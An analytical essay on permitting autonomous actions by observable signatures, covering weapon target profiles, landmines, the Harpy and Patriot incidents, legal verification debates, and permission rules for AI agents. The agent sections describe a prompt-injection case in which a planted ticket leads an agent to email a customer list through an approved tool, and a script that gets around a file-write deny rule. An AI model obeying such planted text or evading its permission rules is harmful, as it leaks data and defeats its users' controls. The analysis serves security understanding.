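# Permitting AI Agent Actions by Observable Signature, and the Problem of Spoofing

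## What it means to permit an action by its signature

A signature rule allows a machine to act, or stops it from acting, according to a pattern in the data it receives. Whoever writes the rule chooses the pattern in advance. The machine then checks incoming data against the pattern and acts on the result, without anyone reviewing the individual case. Armed forces, mail providers and software companies all use such rules.

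One example is the loitering munition, such as the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on something that gives off a particular radar signature, as Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi explain in *Target profiles and labels* (2021). A mail filter may move every message containing the words "unclaimed inheritance" to the junk folder. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs and services, work under similar rules. A programmer who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can approve in advance any command that begins with "ls", the instruction for listing files, so the agent doesn't have to stop and ask.

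In each case, someone other than the rule's author influences the data. Radar crews choose when to transmit, spammers choose their words, and strangers write many of the web pages and files that an agent reads before it picks a command. The question is when a signature can safely define what an autonomous system may do despite this influence.

### Signatures and the cases they catch

A signature is a pattern in observable data that a rule uses, by itself, to decide whether an action may go ahead. It may be a radar frequency, a phrase or the first letters of a command. The intended set, T, contains the cases in which the rule's author wants the action to happen. The matching set, S, contains every case that fits the signature. For the loitering munition, T might contain the radars of enemy air-defence batteries, while S contains every source of a similar enough signal, regardless of its owner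 or purpose.

Where a match triggers the action, two kinds of error can follow:

- A wrongful permit is an action that the rule lets through although it lies outside the intended set. These cases make up S ∖ T ("S minus T"), everything in S that is not in T.
- A wrongful refusal is an action that the rule stops although it lies inside the intended set. These cases make up T ∖ S.

The rule is error-free only if S and T are the same set. This is seldom possible, because T usually depends on facts such as ownership, purpose or legal status, while S depends on what a sensor can measure or a filter can read.

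### Target profiles

In debates about autonomous weapons, a signature of this sort is usually called a target profile. It is the set of sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force without a further human decision. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises weapons, set out the idea in a discussion paper of August 2019. In the process he describes, sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyses the data, and if the analysis finds that the conditions hold, the weapon applies force at that time and place. A commander may limit the area and duration of the process, but no person assesses the sensor data while it runs.

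Moyes contrasts this with older ways of aiming. A gunner who fires an artillery shell applies force to a "where and when". The gunner or a commander has judged where the target is, so the shell needs no description of it. A naval mine or a missile-defence battery applies force to a "what". Its commander knows what kind of thing it will strike, but events around it determine where and when. Some guided missiles fall in between. A person selects a particular radar signal for the missile to home in on, so someone has at least judged that signal.

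A profile can describe a target only by what the weapon's sensors can detect. Many landmines use weight, certain torpedoes use sound, some anti-armour weapons use the shape of a heat source, and counter-missile systems use radar returns. Moyes therefore calls a profile "only an approximation of intent", and some profiles are much closer approximations than others. If a system recognises the acoustic signature of individual enemy ships, S may contain almost nothing outside T, but if it recognises the heat of vehicle engines in general, S contains every warm engine in the area.

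The engine example shows that the size of the error depends on the surroundings as well as the profile. Suppose an area holds m military and c civilian vehicles, all of which fit the profile and are equally likely to trigger the weapon first. A single shot then has a c/(m + c) chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. For the same weapon, that chance is zero when three military vehicles are alone in a desert and 75 per cent when they are on a road with nine civilian ones. Moyes concludes that commanders need to know everything that fits a profile, including things they do not want to attack, before they can judge whether a given use is lawful.

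Close supervision reduces the danger but does not remove it. Operators normally run missile-defence systems for short periods and under tight limits, yet Minor and colleagues point out that the systems have struck civilian aircraft that matched the profile.

Governments have disagreed about whether such simple systems belong in the debate on autonomous weapons. In 2018, France and Germany argued that the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons should cover only fully autonomous weapons, which they believed did not yet exist. Moyes preferred to start from what existing and imagined systems share, which is that they apply force in response to sensor data. This is the better starting point for the question of signatures, since a spring under a metal plate is enough to produce wrongful permits. The diplomatic question remains open. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks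 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia left states with a diluted agreement in November 2026, which did not settle whether future rules would bind them.

### Two landmines

Landmines have about the simplest profile possible. In Moyes's illustration, an anti-personnel mine explodes when something presses on it with more than 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine explodes at more than 150 kg. The two differ only in this threshold and the size of the charge.

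The soldiers who lay the mine with the 10 kg fuse intend it for enemy soldiers. Almost every soldier who steps on it will weigh more than 10 kg, so T ∖ S is close to empty. S ∖ T is very large, because the fuse also responds to farmers, most children, many animals and every vehicle. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual survey by campaigners against mines, describes the casualties as whoever triggers the mine, "whether a child or a soldier".

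The 150 kg fuse has a smaller matching set, which lies wholly inside the first one because anything that presses with more than 150 kg also presses with more than 10. Its intended set is different too, since the soldiers who lay it want to stop military vehicles. Buses, tractors and ambulances also match. People on foot can match as well, even though hardly anyone weighs 150 kg, because the fuse responds to force and a moving body can press on the ground with much more than its weight. Moyes cites research from 2001 for the British charity Landmine Action, in which sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can easily exceed 150 kg of downward force. Jumping down from the back of a light goods vehicle can also be enough.

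Actual fuses vary in the weight that triggers them. In the 2021 discussion, Moyes gave 5 or 10 kg as typical for anti-personnel mines and "maybe 30, 50 kilograms or more" for anti-vehicle mines. An adult walking normally would set off an anti-vehicle mine at the lower end of that range, which is why diplomats have argued over such "sensitive fuzes". Russia told the UN talks in 2003 that modern fuses for mines other than anti-personnel ones could classify their object with a probability above 0.95. But if a fuse errs once in twenty encounters, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n encounters is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which exceeds one half after 14 encounters. Moyes makes the general point that the longer a system runs and the more things it encounters, the more likely an unintended result becomes.

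A signature can also become less accurate over time, because T can shrink while S stays the same. When a war ends there are no enemy soldiers left to stop, so T is empty and every explosion is a wrongful permit. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that casualties in Syria rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, as civilians came home after the fall of the Assad government. Different people were now walking over the same fuses. Campaigners recorded 6,929 casualties worldwide that year, about 84 per cent of them civilians. These counts include casualties from other unexploded ordnance, some of which people pick up or handle, so they do not measure the error of pressure fuses alone. A higher threshold does not guarantee less harm to civilians. SIPRI (2014), the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that in some countries anti-vehicle mines had become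 a greater threat to civilians than anti-personnel mines.

### Why people still want such rules

Despite that record, signature rules have advantages. They are fast. A missile-defence system compares an incoming object's speed, direction and radar return with a target profile in less time than a crew would need to discuss it. They also work where no person can be present or knows where to look. Moyes lists among the military attractions of target profiles the ability to strike targets whose exact position no commander knows and to watch an area for longer. He adds that a weapon that finds its own target may need less explosive force than one that must cover a whole neighbourhood.

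People can also check a rule before anyone uses it. Lawyers can review a profile, engineers can test it against objects it should ignore, and a security team can read a list of approved commands line by line. This works only if people can understand the pattern. Moyes warns that when engineers build a profile by machine learning, it may be impossible to say which features of an object trigger recognition, and the objects that match by mistake may look nothing like the target to a person.

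Finally, applying the rule requires no judgement at the moment of action. For an AI agent working unattended overnight, Anthropic offers a mode that refuses every call the agent would otherwise have to ask a person about. Whoever wrote the rule exercised that judgement earlier, knowing less about the case than a person on the spot would. Moyes describes a target profile as a "bundle of assumptions about the outside world", which is equally true of a mail filter.

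### When someone else controls the data

The errors so far occur because the pattern is crude and the world is varied. No one is deliberately making a skipping child look like a truck. The problem changes when an adversary deliberately makes a forbidden action match a permitted signature.

Let o(x) be the data that a case x produces at the sensor or filter. Then S is the set of all x for which o(x) fits the signature. Whether x belongs to T depends on facts about x itself, such as whose radar it is, what the message is for, or what the command will do. Someone who can change o(x) without changing those facts can therefore move x into or out of S without affecting whether it belongs to T. Spoofing means deliberately making something show a signature that does not belong to it, as when a decoy transmitter copies a radar's signal and enters S without being an air-defence battery. Withholding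 means deliberately not showing a signature that one would normally show, as when a real battery switches off its transmitter and leaves S, though it is still a battery.

This undermines the ordinary way of measuring how good a rule is. A company that tests a filter on ten thousand everyday messages learns how often everyday messages match, but it learns little about a sender who knows the filter and writes each message to match it. The calculation about the mine's fuse relied on errors falling at random, but an adversary looks for one error and repeats it. A rule with a tiny error rate in testing can therefore fail every time against someone who has found such an error.

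### Allowlists, denylists and tool calls

How an adversary exploits the gap depends on whether a match permits or refuses an action. An allowlist permits actions that match and, by default, refuses all others or refers them to a person, while a denylist refuses actions that match and permits all others by default. The default applies to any action that the list's author did not foresee, so such an action gets through a denylist but not an allowlist.

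AI agents run under both. A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a tool for running commands and the command to run. Ordinary software around the model checks the request against the rules and runs the tool if they permit it. It then passes the result back to the model, which writes its next request. AgentScope's *Overview*, the documentation for an agent-building framework, lists three possible decisions on each call: allow it, deny it or ask the user. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the same three options, which administrators set for each tool. Under Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, administrators can choose by a pattern in the tool's name. In Claude Code, the software checks the deny rules before the allow rules, so a call that matches both does not run.

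A denylist reverses the role of S, since a match stops the action and the rule permits everything outside S. It wrongly permits cases outside both S and T, such as a fraudulent message with none of the listed words. It wrongly refuses cases inside both, such as a solicitor's genuine letter about an unclaimed inheritance. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" obscure this reversal, because a false positive is a wrongful permit under an allowlist, as with the missile launch, but a wrongful refusal under a denylist, as with the solicitor's letter.

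| | Spoofing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| A match triggers the action (radar-seeking weapon, allowlist) | Wrongful permit: the missile flies at a decoy, or a harmful command runs in an approved form | Wrongful refusal: the radar falls silent and the weapon finds no target |
| A match stops the action (spam filter, denylist) | Wrongful refusal: someone slips a listed phrase into a harmless newsletter and the filter junks it | Wrongful permit: the spammer avoids the listed words, or a harmful command runs in an unlisted form |

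So spoofing is the main threat to an allowlist or a weapon's target profile, and withholding is the main threat to a denylist. Withholding is often easier, because an adversary has to satisfy every condition of the signature to enter S but only has to break one to leave it. Anthropic's documentation includes an example. A user can forbid Claude Code to write to a certain folder, and the rule blocks the agent's file-editing tools and common commands that write files. But if the agent runs a script that opens files itself, the script can still write there, because it doesn't match the pattern that the rule blocks. An agent could do this without any adversary involved, simply because a script was the easiest way to finish its task.

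"Dangerous" here means liable to cause a wrongful permit, but in some systems a wrongful refusal is worse. If a missile-defence battery doesn't fire at a real missile because its radar return does not fit the profile, the missile can kill the people below.

Some participants in the UN talks have suggested combining the two kinds of rule in weapons that attack whatever fits one profile unless something nearby fits another, such as the emblem on an ambulance. An opponent can then cause a wrongful permit by faking the first pattern or concealing the second. Mud over an ambulance's emblem can create the same risk by accident. People can also shield a military truck by painting a red cross on it, and if this became common, real ambulances would lose their protection. Moyes also objects that the laws of war presume people and objects to be civilian in cases of doubt, whereas a weapon that spares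 only what it recognises as protected shifts the burden of proof onto civilians. Moyes is less worried by a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because there are few such objects at sea and they appear in predictable ways.

### Prompt injection

With AI agents, an outsider can influence the action itself as well as the data about it. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text, and may mistake one for the other. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. NHI Management Group, which trains security staff to manage the accounts that machines use, lists files, web pages, support tickets, emails and the output of other tools as places where attackers put such text. The agent may then follow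 the instruction using its own legitimate access, so the attacker needs no password.

Suppose a company has an agent that summarises support tickets and emails the summaries to staff, and an allow rule permits calls to its email tool. A ticket arrives containing an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it writes a well-formed call to an approved tool. This is an unusual kind of spoofing, because the attacker never touches the call and the agent itself writes the harmful action as a permitted call. A stricter rule that approved only the company's own addresses would block this email, but not one sending a colleague false figures in response to another planted instruction. If the user had asked for that same email, the tool's name and arguments would have been identical, so any rule that checks only those would have to treat the two calls alike.

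## Weapons that attack radar emissions

An anti-radiation weapon is a missile or drone that homes in on radio emissions, usually those of an air-defence radar. Such a radar finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses and picking up the echoes, so it reveals its position whenever it transmits. The weapon detects the pulses with a receiver and steers towards their source. Air forces use these weapons against radars that would otherwise guide missiles towards their aircraft.

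A radar emission is a much better signature than weight on a fuse, because few things other than air-defence radars transmit as they do, while farmers, cattle and buses can all put weight on a fuse. If any signature can safely define what an autonomous weapon may attack, a radar emission is a strong candidate.

### How the Harpy and the HARM find their targets

The Harpy is the standard example of an anti-radiation weapon that finds targets for itself. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, describes it as "fully autonomous" and as sensor and shooter in one platform. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out the sequence from public descriptions:

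1. Before launch, the operators program the weapon with an area in which to loiter.
2. The weapon flies there and circles while its receiver searches for radar emissions.
3. Software on board compares each emission with a stored library of signatures from known hostile air-defence systems.
4. If an emission matches, the weapon dives on its source. No person confirms the choice.
5. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack.

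The operators can therefore launch a Harpy without knowing where any radar is. According to the journalist Kelsey Atherton, whom Sari quotes, the weapon can search for 2.5 hours and has a range of more than 300 miles.

The American High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile, or HARM, also homes on emissions, but a person has normally picked out the radar before firing. The missile's flight is short, and it uses the signal only to hit that radar more accurately, so in Sari's view it does not select a target. This depends on how people use the missile as well as on how engineers built it. Sari notes that if operators widen the release settings so that such a weapon may attack any radar of a certain class within a search area, it starts to resemble the Harpy.

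Each HARM shot is normally intended for one radar that someone has assessed, whereas people approve a class of radars for the Harpy and the weapon finds individual radars in that class.

Sari also distinguishes the Harpy from a landmine, because the Harpy searches for targets while a mine waits for something to set it off. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* puts mines and some loitering munitions under one definition, much as Moyes does. A weapon that searches encounters more objects than a mine, but it makes the same kind of errors.

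### The Harpy as a permission rule

In the notation introduced for signatures, the Harpy may attack an emitter x if x is in the assigned area, the weapon is still on its search, the emission o(x) fits an entry in the library closely enough, and x keeps transmitting until impact. Each of these four conditions is safe only if something else is true as well:

| Part of the rule | What must hold for an attack | What the operators are assuming |
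|---|---|---|
| Place | The emitter is in the assigned area | The area contains no matching radar that they would want to spare |
| Duration | The weapon is still searching | Nothing important has changed since launch |
| Signature | The emission fits an entry in the library | Only enemy air-defence systems transmit in this way |
| Abort condition | The radar is still transmitting | A radar that keeps transmitting is still a proper target |

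Limits on place and duration reduce the number of objects that match the signature, but they give the weapon no information about the object it attacks. The abort condition repeats the signature test at a later moment, so it adds less than it may seem to. It prevents a strike on a radar that has stopped emitting, which lets radar crews avoid attack by switching the radar off. But if an ambulance parks beside the radar during the weapon's dive, the attack continues because the radar is still emitting.

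### The case for the rule

The best argument that this rule is safe comes from Sari's analysis of what the law requires before an attack. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or order an attack must take every feasible step to check that its objectives are military ones. Sari divides this duty of target verification into four tasks:

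- gathering information about the possible target;
- assessing how reliable the information is;
- legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the target counts in law as a military objective;
- individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one to which the other findings apply.

When an army uses a Harpy, people complete the legal classification of targets before launch. They decide that active hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, assemble a library of signals to represent this category, and set how certain a match must be. The weapon gathers some of the information by detecting emissions, compares them with the library, and selects a specific target when it finds a match.

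Sari argues that the machine does only a modest share of the work. What the Harpy detects, which Sari calls "the hostile emission", is also what places a radar in the category that the operators approved. A match therefore applies their legal judgement directly, and the weapon need not separately judge what the object is. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the target, so it does not have to track one object among several over time.

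The ICRC lists military radars, along with tanks and warships, among "military objectives by nature", whose contribution to the fighting varies less with circumstances than that of other objects. A hotel, for example, becomes a military objective when troops move in and may stop being one when they leave. A judgement about military radars as a class is therefore less likely to go out of date between launch and strike.

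### Defining features and proxy features

Sari contrasts the Harpy with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. According to Rafael, the bomb uses deep learning before the strike to learn the characteristics of a type of target, then compares its camera images with them. In standard use, an operator chooses the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael leaves users to set their own policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another.

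Sari imagines a more autonomous version of such a weapon, which would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown. It would classify each object it detected, rank those that qualified as targets, and track the one it selected until impact. People would still decide which categories it could attack and how certain a match had to be. But the weapon would recognise a gun by learned proxies for the legally relevant facts, so its reliability would depend on how closely those proxies correlated with the facts. Sari adds that if the software adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds as it learned, it would become hard to tell whether the software was applying a person's legal judgement or making a new one.

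A defining feature is part of what makes something a member of a category, while a proxy feature only tends to accompany membership. Transmitting is a defining feature of an active radar. Tracks and a long barrel are proxy features of a self-propelled gun, since a wooden model could have both and a real gun under a tarpaulin may show neither.

The distinction supports the Harpy less than it first appears to, because a feature can define a category by being either necessary or sufficient for membership. If the feature is necessary, every member of the intended set T has it, so T lies inside the matching set S and the rule produces no wrongful refusals. The rule avoids wrongful permits only if the feature is sufficient, meaning that everything with the feature belongs to T and S lies inside T. Transmission is necessary for being an active enemy radar but not sufficient, even when the signal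 matches a particular radar type perfectly, because "enemy" is not a property of the signal.

Sari's phrase "the hostile emission" thus combines the emission, which a receiver can measure, with hostility, which it cannot. Whoever compiles the library labels an entry hostile based on intelligence about who owns that equipment. The weapon then applies the label to every emission that matches the entry.

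### What an emission does not show

Suppose the receiver identifies the type of radar correctly. Two further things must be true before a strike falls inside the intended set: the enemy must be operating the radar, and an attack on it at that moment must be lawful. The probability of a proper strike is therefore a product:

P(proper strike | match) = P(right type | match) × P(enemy operates it | right type, match) × P(attack is lawful | enemy operates it, right type, match)

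Suppose that 99 per cent of matching emissions come from the listed type of radar, the enemy operates 80 per cent of those radars, and 90 per cent of the enemy ones could lawfully be attacked. About 71 per cent of matches are then proper targets. A perfect receiver would raise that to just 72 per cent, because better signal analysis improves only the first figure.

Capture is the simplest way for the second factor to fall. If an army seizes an enemy air-defence battery and switches it on, the radar is no longer in T, but it is still in S because it sends out the same pulses as before. Two armies can also own the same equipment from the start. Russia and Ukraine both had Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence systems when Russia invaded in 2022, so a library entry broad enough to cover the whole S-300 family would have matched radars on both sides.

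Civilian radars are a smaller problem for a well-made library. Airports, weather services and merchant ships use radar, but most of their equipment transmits differently from the radar that guides a missile battery, so a library limited to specific military types should not match their signals. A long-range radar that serves both air defence and civil air traffic control is harder to classify. Its use may make it a military objective, but the ICRC considers general target profiles badly suited to such objects because their status depends on circumstances that can change quickly.

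Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, raised a different difficulty in a 2026 interview with the example of a radar on a school or hospital. The weapon may correctly match the radar to a listed type, and the enemy may be using it against aircraft. But the rule of proportionality also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage". An identical radar could therefore be a lawful target in an empty field but not on a hospital. The emission alone does not provide the information needed to make this comparison.

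The expected civilian harm and the military advantage can both change during a flight. The ICRC points out that the harm depends on where and when the strike happens, and that the advantage of destroying identical objects varies with the wider military situation. A radar covering the route of an air raid matters a great deal before the raid, but perhaps very little once the aircraft have returned.

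An opponent can exploit this without any spoofing. If soldiers move a real radar onto a hospital roof, the radar no longer clearly belongs to the intended set, but the weapon receives the same signal as before.

The camera-guided weapon may have an advantage in this situation, because its view could include the building under the radar, and its designers could in principle write software to recognise a building. IAI's brochure mentions only an anti-radiation seeker for the Harpy. A sensor that is excellent at identifying an object may therefore be useless for detecting its surroundings.

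A stricter matching threshold does not solve the problem either. Sari suggests that a machine can comply with the law's presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level. But the Harpy's confidence reflects how well an emission matches a library entry. Emissions from a captured radar, or from one on a hospital, could match an entry perfectly and so pass any threshold.

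The same limit affects how the weapon assesses reliability. Sari cites a manual on air and missile warfare that tells people checking a target to allow for enemy disinformation. An analyst might ask why a battery that had been careful for weeks was suddenly transmitting in the open. Comparing its signal with stored ones would give no reason for suspicion, because a good enough imitation matches as well as the original.

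The argument for the Harpy holds if only the enemy has radars of the listed types in the area, and if no civilians or protected buildings are near any of them for as long as the search lasts. This could be true of a short operation over open desert against an enemy with distinctive equipment. In that case, much of the reason to expect the weapon to hit only enemy radars, without harming civilians or protected buildings, is the operators' knowledge of the area rather than the signature.

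### When someone has to verify the target

Lawyers disagree about who must establish these further facts, and when. The ICRC's position, first published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, is that people must make the legal assessments and cannot delegate them to machines. Since nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon starts its search, people have to make those assessments beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon.

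A commander must then be satisfied that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This means establishing before launch that set S lies inside set T. For a Harpy, the commander has to know which radars in the area could match and what is likely to be near each one. The ICRC also says that users must understand how a weapon will react to deception such as spoofing.

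The ICRC wants a treaty that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Anti-radar weapons meet the first condition fairly easily, but the second would rule out their use over most towns.

Sari rejects the ICRC's account of timing. The duty in Article 57 concerns "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people and objects. When operators launch a Harpy, they have no particular radar to verify, so they cannot fully meet the duty at that point. In support, Sari cites a judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose appeals judges refused to treat the character of a zone as proof that attacks within it were lawful. NATO's targeting doctrine likewise calls for positive identification of the target immediately before an attack, even when headquarters approved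 it days earlier.

Sari argues that this creates a dilemma for the ICRC. If only people may make legal assessments, and part of the assessment must wait until the weapon finds its target, then no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most governments do not. Sari would drop the premise that only people may make the assessments, and instead ask whether a machine can perform a given task to the standard the law sets for people.

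The ICRC could reply that a commander who knows that every emitter able to trigger the weapon is a lawful target does not need to know which one the weapon will find. The logic is sound, but an opponent can invalidate that knowledge by moving one radar, and a search lasting hours gives the opponent time to do so. Sari's insistence that the duty continues until the strike takes better account of this.

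Yet Sari's position creates its own difficulty for the Harpy. If verification is incomplete at launch, so is the judgement of proportionality, which depends on knowing the actual target and its surroundings. Sari sees three ways to complete it:

- The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the judgement, at the cost of speed.
- The weapon can make the judgement itself, although Sari reports near-universal agreement that the rule is among the hardest to apply and that current AI is not up to it.
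- The weapon can break off as soon as it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful to the army.

A Harpy that works as publicly described does none of these. No person confirms the target, its receiver does not detect civilians, and the only automatic abort described is for when the radar stops emitting. Its operators would have to choose an area and a time in which no question of proportionality could reasonably arise. In practice, Sari's position therefore comes close to what the ICRC demands, although the two hold opposite views of when the duty ends.

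Under either view, a commander can comply with the law and still destroy the wrong object, because the duty is to do what is feasible. States differ on how sure an attacker must be. Norway's military manual requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, whereas France and Spain require reasonable certainty. In the invented example above, about 79 per cent of matches were enemy radars of the right type. That would meet the Norwegian standard on the target's status, but would probably fall short of the French and Spanish one.

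### The UN texts

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts has been drafting possible rules on autonomous weapons in a document called the rolling text. The 5 June 2026 version, which Sari analyses, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if people have defined the set of possible targets in advance, but not if the people responsible for the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". The description therefore covers the Harpy but not a HARM fired at a chosen radar.

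The June text contains less about verification. It requires users to comply with existing law and calls for human judgement and control, but not constant direct control. One clause refers to "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari observes that this could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, as the ICRC holds, or only that a person must be accountable for assessments that a machine helps to make.

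The experts returned to the wording at their final session, which opened on 31 August. According to a UN transcript, Nigeria supported a proposal to exclude only a "specific" group of targets. Another UN transcript shows that the experts took this phrase to mean a group that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. This reading leaves little doubt that the Harpy counts as autonomous, since a library of radar types describes a class.

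One delegation objected to an amendment that would have made the moment of engagement part of the test for autonomy. According to another UN transcript, it argued that the essential question was who determines the target, regardless of when the weapon carries out that choice. On this approach, a missile would not be autonomous if a person had chosen its target radar, even if it took a long time to get there.

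None of this is binding law. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that no part had consensus until the whole text did. States agreed in November 2026 to give the experts 2027 and 2028 to prepare an international instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia maintained that the law of war already governs these weapons. For now, that law applies to a Harpy launch, including the duty to verify, about which Sari and the ICRC disagree.

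## What a narrower signature gains and costs

If a signature catches things its author never meant to include, the obvious remedy is to make it narrower. An air force worried about friendly S-300 radars could limit that entry in the Harpy's library to a version that only the enemy owns. But "narrow" can mean three different things, and this change achieves just one of them:

- Few observations match the signature, so the matching set is small.
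- The machine can take few kinds of action when it finds a match.
- Little harm can follow from an action, even a wrong one.

A rule can be narrow in one of these ways and wide in another:

| Rule | What matches | What the machine can do | Possible harm from one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Anything over 10 kg | Explode once | Death or injury of one or a few people |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Anything over 150 kg | Explode once | Destruction of a bus |
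| Approval for any command that lists files | Thousands of different commands | List files | Someone learns file names |
| Approval for one exact command that deletes a customer database | A single line of text | Delete the database | Loss of the company's records |

The anti-vehicle mine matches fewer things than the anti-personnel mine but carries more explosive, so each error is likely to be worse. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, aims to minimise the "probability and consequences" of failures. Matching fewer things mainly reduces the probability, while limits on action and harm mainly reduce the consequences. Moyes adds in the Article 36 paper that the consequences depend on how many times a weapon may apply force and on the scale of each strike. A commander needs to know more about the target's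 surroundings when using a warhead that throws fragments over a wide area than when using a single bullet, which is difficult when nobody knows in advance where the weapon will strike.

### Arguments for narrow rules

If an engineer adds a condition to a signature, so that an emission must have the right pulse length as well as the right frequency, the matching set S can lose members but cannot gain any. The set of wrongful permits, S ∖ T, therefore shrinks or stays the same.

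Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, makes another argument, about testing, in Mind Matters' 2023 article *US Military Updates Autonomous Killer Robot Policy*. He argues that the number of possible contingencies can grow exponentially with a system's complexity, so designers should keep an autonomous weapon's job "as narrow and simple as possible". The Harpy is the model example because it has a single job, whereas a self-driving car must cope with countless situations.

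*Exponential Contingency Explosion* (Haug, Marks and Dembski, 2022) counts each distinct combination of sensor readings and surroundings as a contingency. If a system has *a* sensors with *s* possible readings each, and its surroundings have *e* features with *t* possible states each, there are *s*ᵃ × *t*ᵉ contingencies. Twenty yes-or-no sensors alone give just over a million combinations (2²⁰), too many for engineers to test one by one. The formula gives the worst case, in which the system combines all its readings in every decision. If each sensor works independently, the sensors contribute only *s* × *a* contingencies, or 40 in this example.

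The argument supports simplicity, but a simple system can still have a large matching set. A landmine has one sensor with two possible readings, so it is about as simple as a weapon can be, yet its signature matches almost everything that walks. Adding conditions to a signature shrinks the matching set but makes the system more complex. Ten more yes-or-no conditions multiply the possible combinations of readings by 1,024.

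The formula also includes the surroundings, however few sensors a weapon has. Ten yes-or-no facts about a place, such as whether a hospital is near the radar, give 1,024 situations for each reading. The Harpy's receiver could not distinguish many of these. A simple weapon is easy to predict once its reading is known, but the reading may reveal little about the situation. Haug and colleagues' model also cannot support their statement that anti-radiation missiles have "historically worked without flaw", because the model assumes flawless components and counts situations rather than errors.

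### The targets a narrow profile misses

Moyes notes that a very narrow profile may be useful in only a few settings and may miss intended targets whose sensor data do not match it closely enough. For example, an entry that describes a radar's pulses too exactly might not match the same model after a repair or a software update. Adding a condition to a signature cannot increase wrongful permits, but it cannot reduce wrongful refusals, T ∖ S, either. To reduce both, engineers need a better sensor or a more informative feature.

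A weapon with a cruder target profile misses fewer targets but strikes more of the wrong things, and Moyes says it may need stricter controls on where and when people use it. An army can compensate for such a profile by fighting in an empty area, if one is available.

How many more real targets a system misses when its profile is tightened depends on how tight the profile already is. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that flag a person who matches at least a set number of attributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an innocent person matches two attributes on average and a real target matches eight. Under the model's assumptions, requiring three matches flags 32 per cent of innocent people, requiring six flags 1.7 per cent and requiring nine flags about 0.02 per cent. The system misses few real targets until the requirement passes eight, after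 which its hit rate falls exponentially. To find where this drop begins in practice, engineers need to know how real targets vary, and in peacetime they may have few recordings of an enemy's radars.

### The shooting down of Tornado ZG710

Two incidents in the 2003 Iraq war show how such errors happen without any attempt at deception. Both involved Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Its permitted actions were therefore fairly narrow.

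In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the RAF Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar began to track the aircraft. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards the battery. The system sent an identification query and received no reply, though a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

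The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the official summary of the RAF inquiry, describes how the computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an identification reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been "much tauter, based on the known threat from Iraq".

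The missing reply probably came from a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had found the aircraft's encrypted transponder working before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The missing reply was weak evidence of a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder fails to answer just as every anti-radiation missile does. Since the flight criteria were broad enough to include an aircraft coming in to land, a reply was the main thing that could keep that aircraft from matching.

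A narrower signature might have saved the Tornado's crew, although the Ministry of Defence summary does not establish that the aircraft would have fallen outside it. Defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed.

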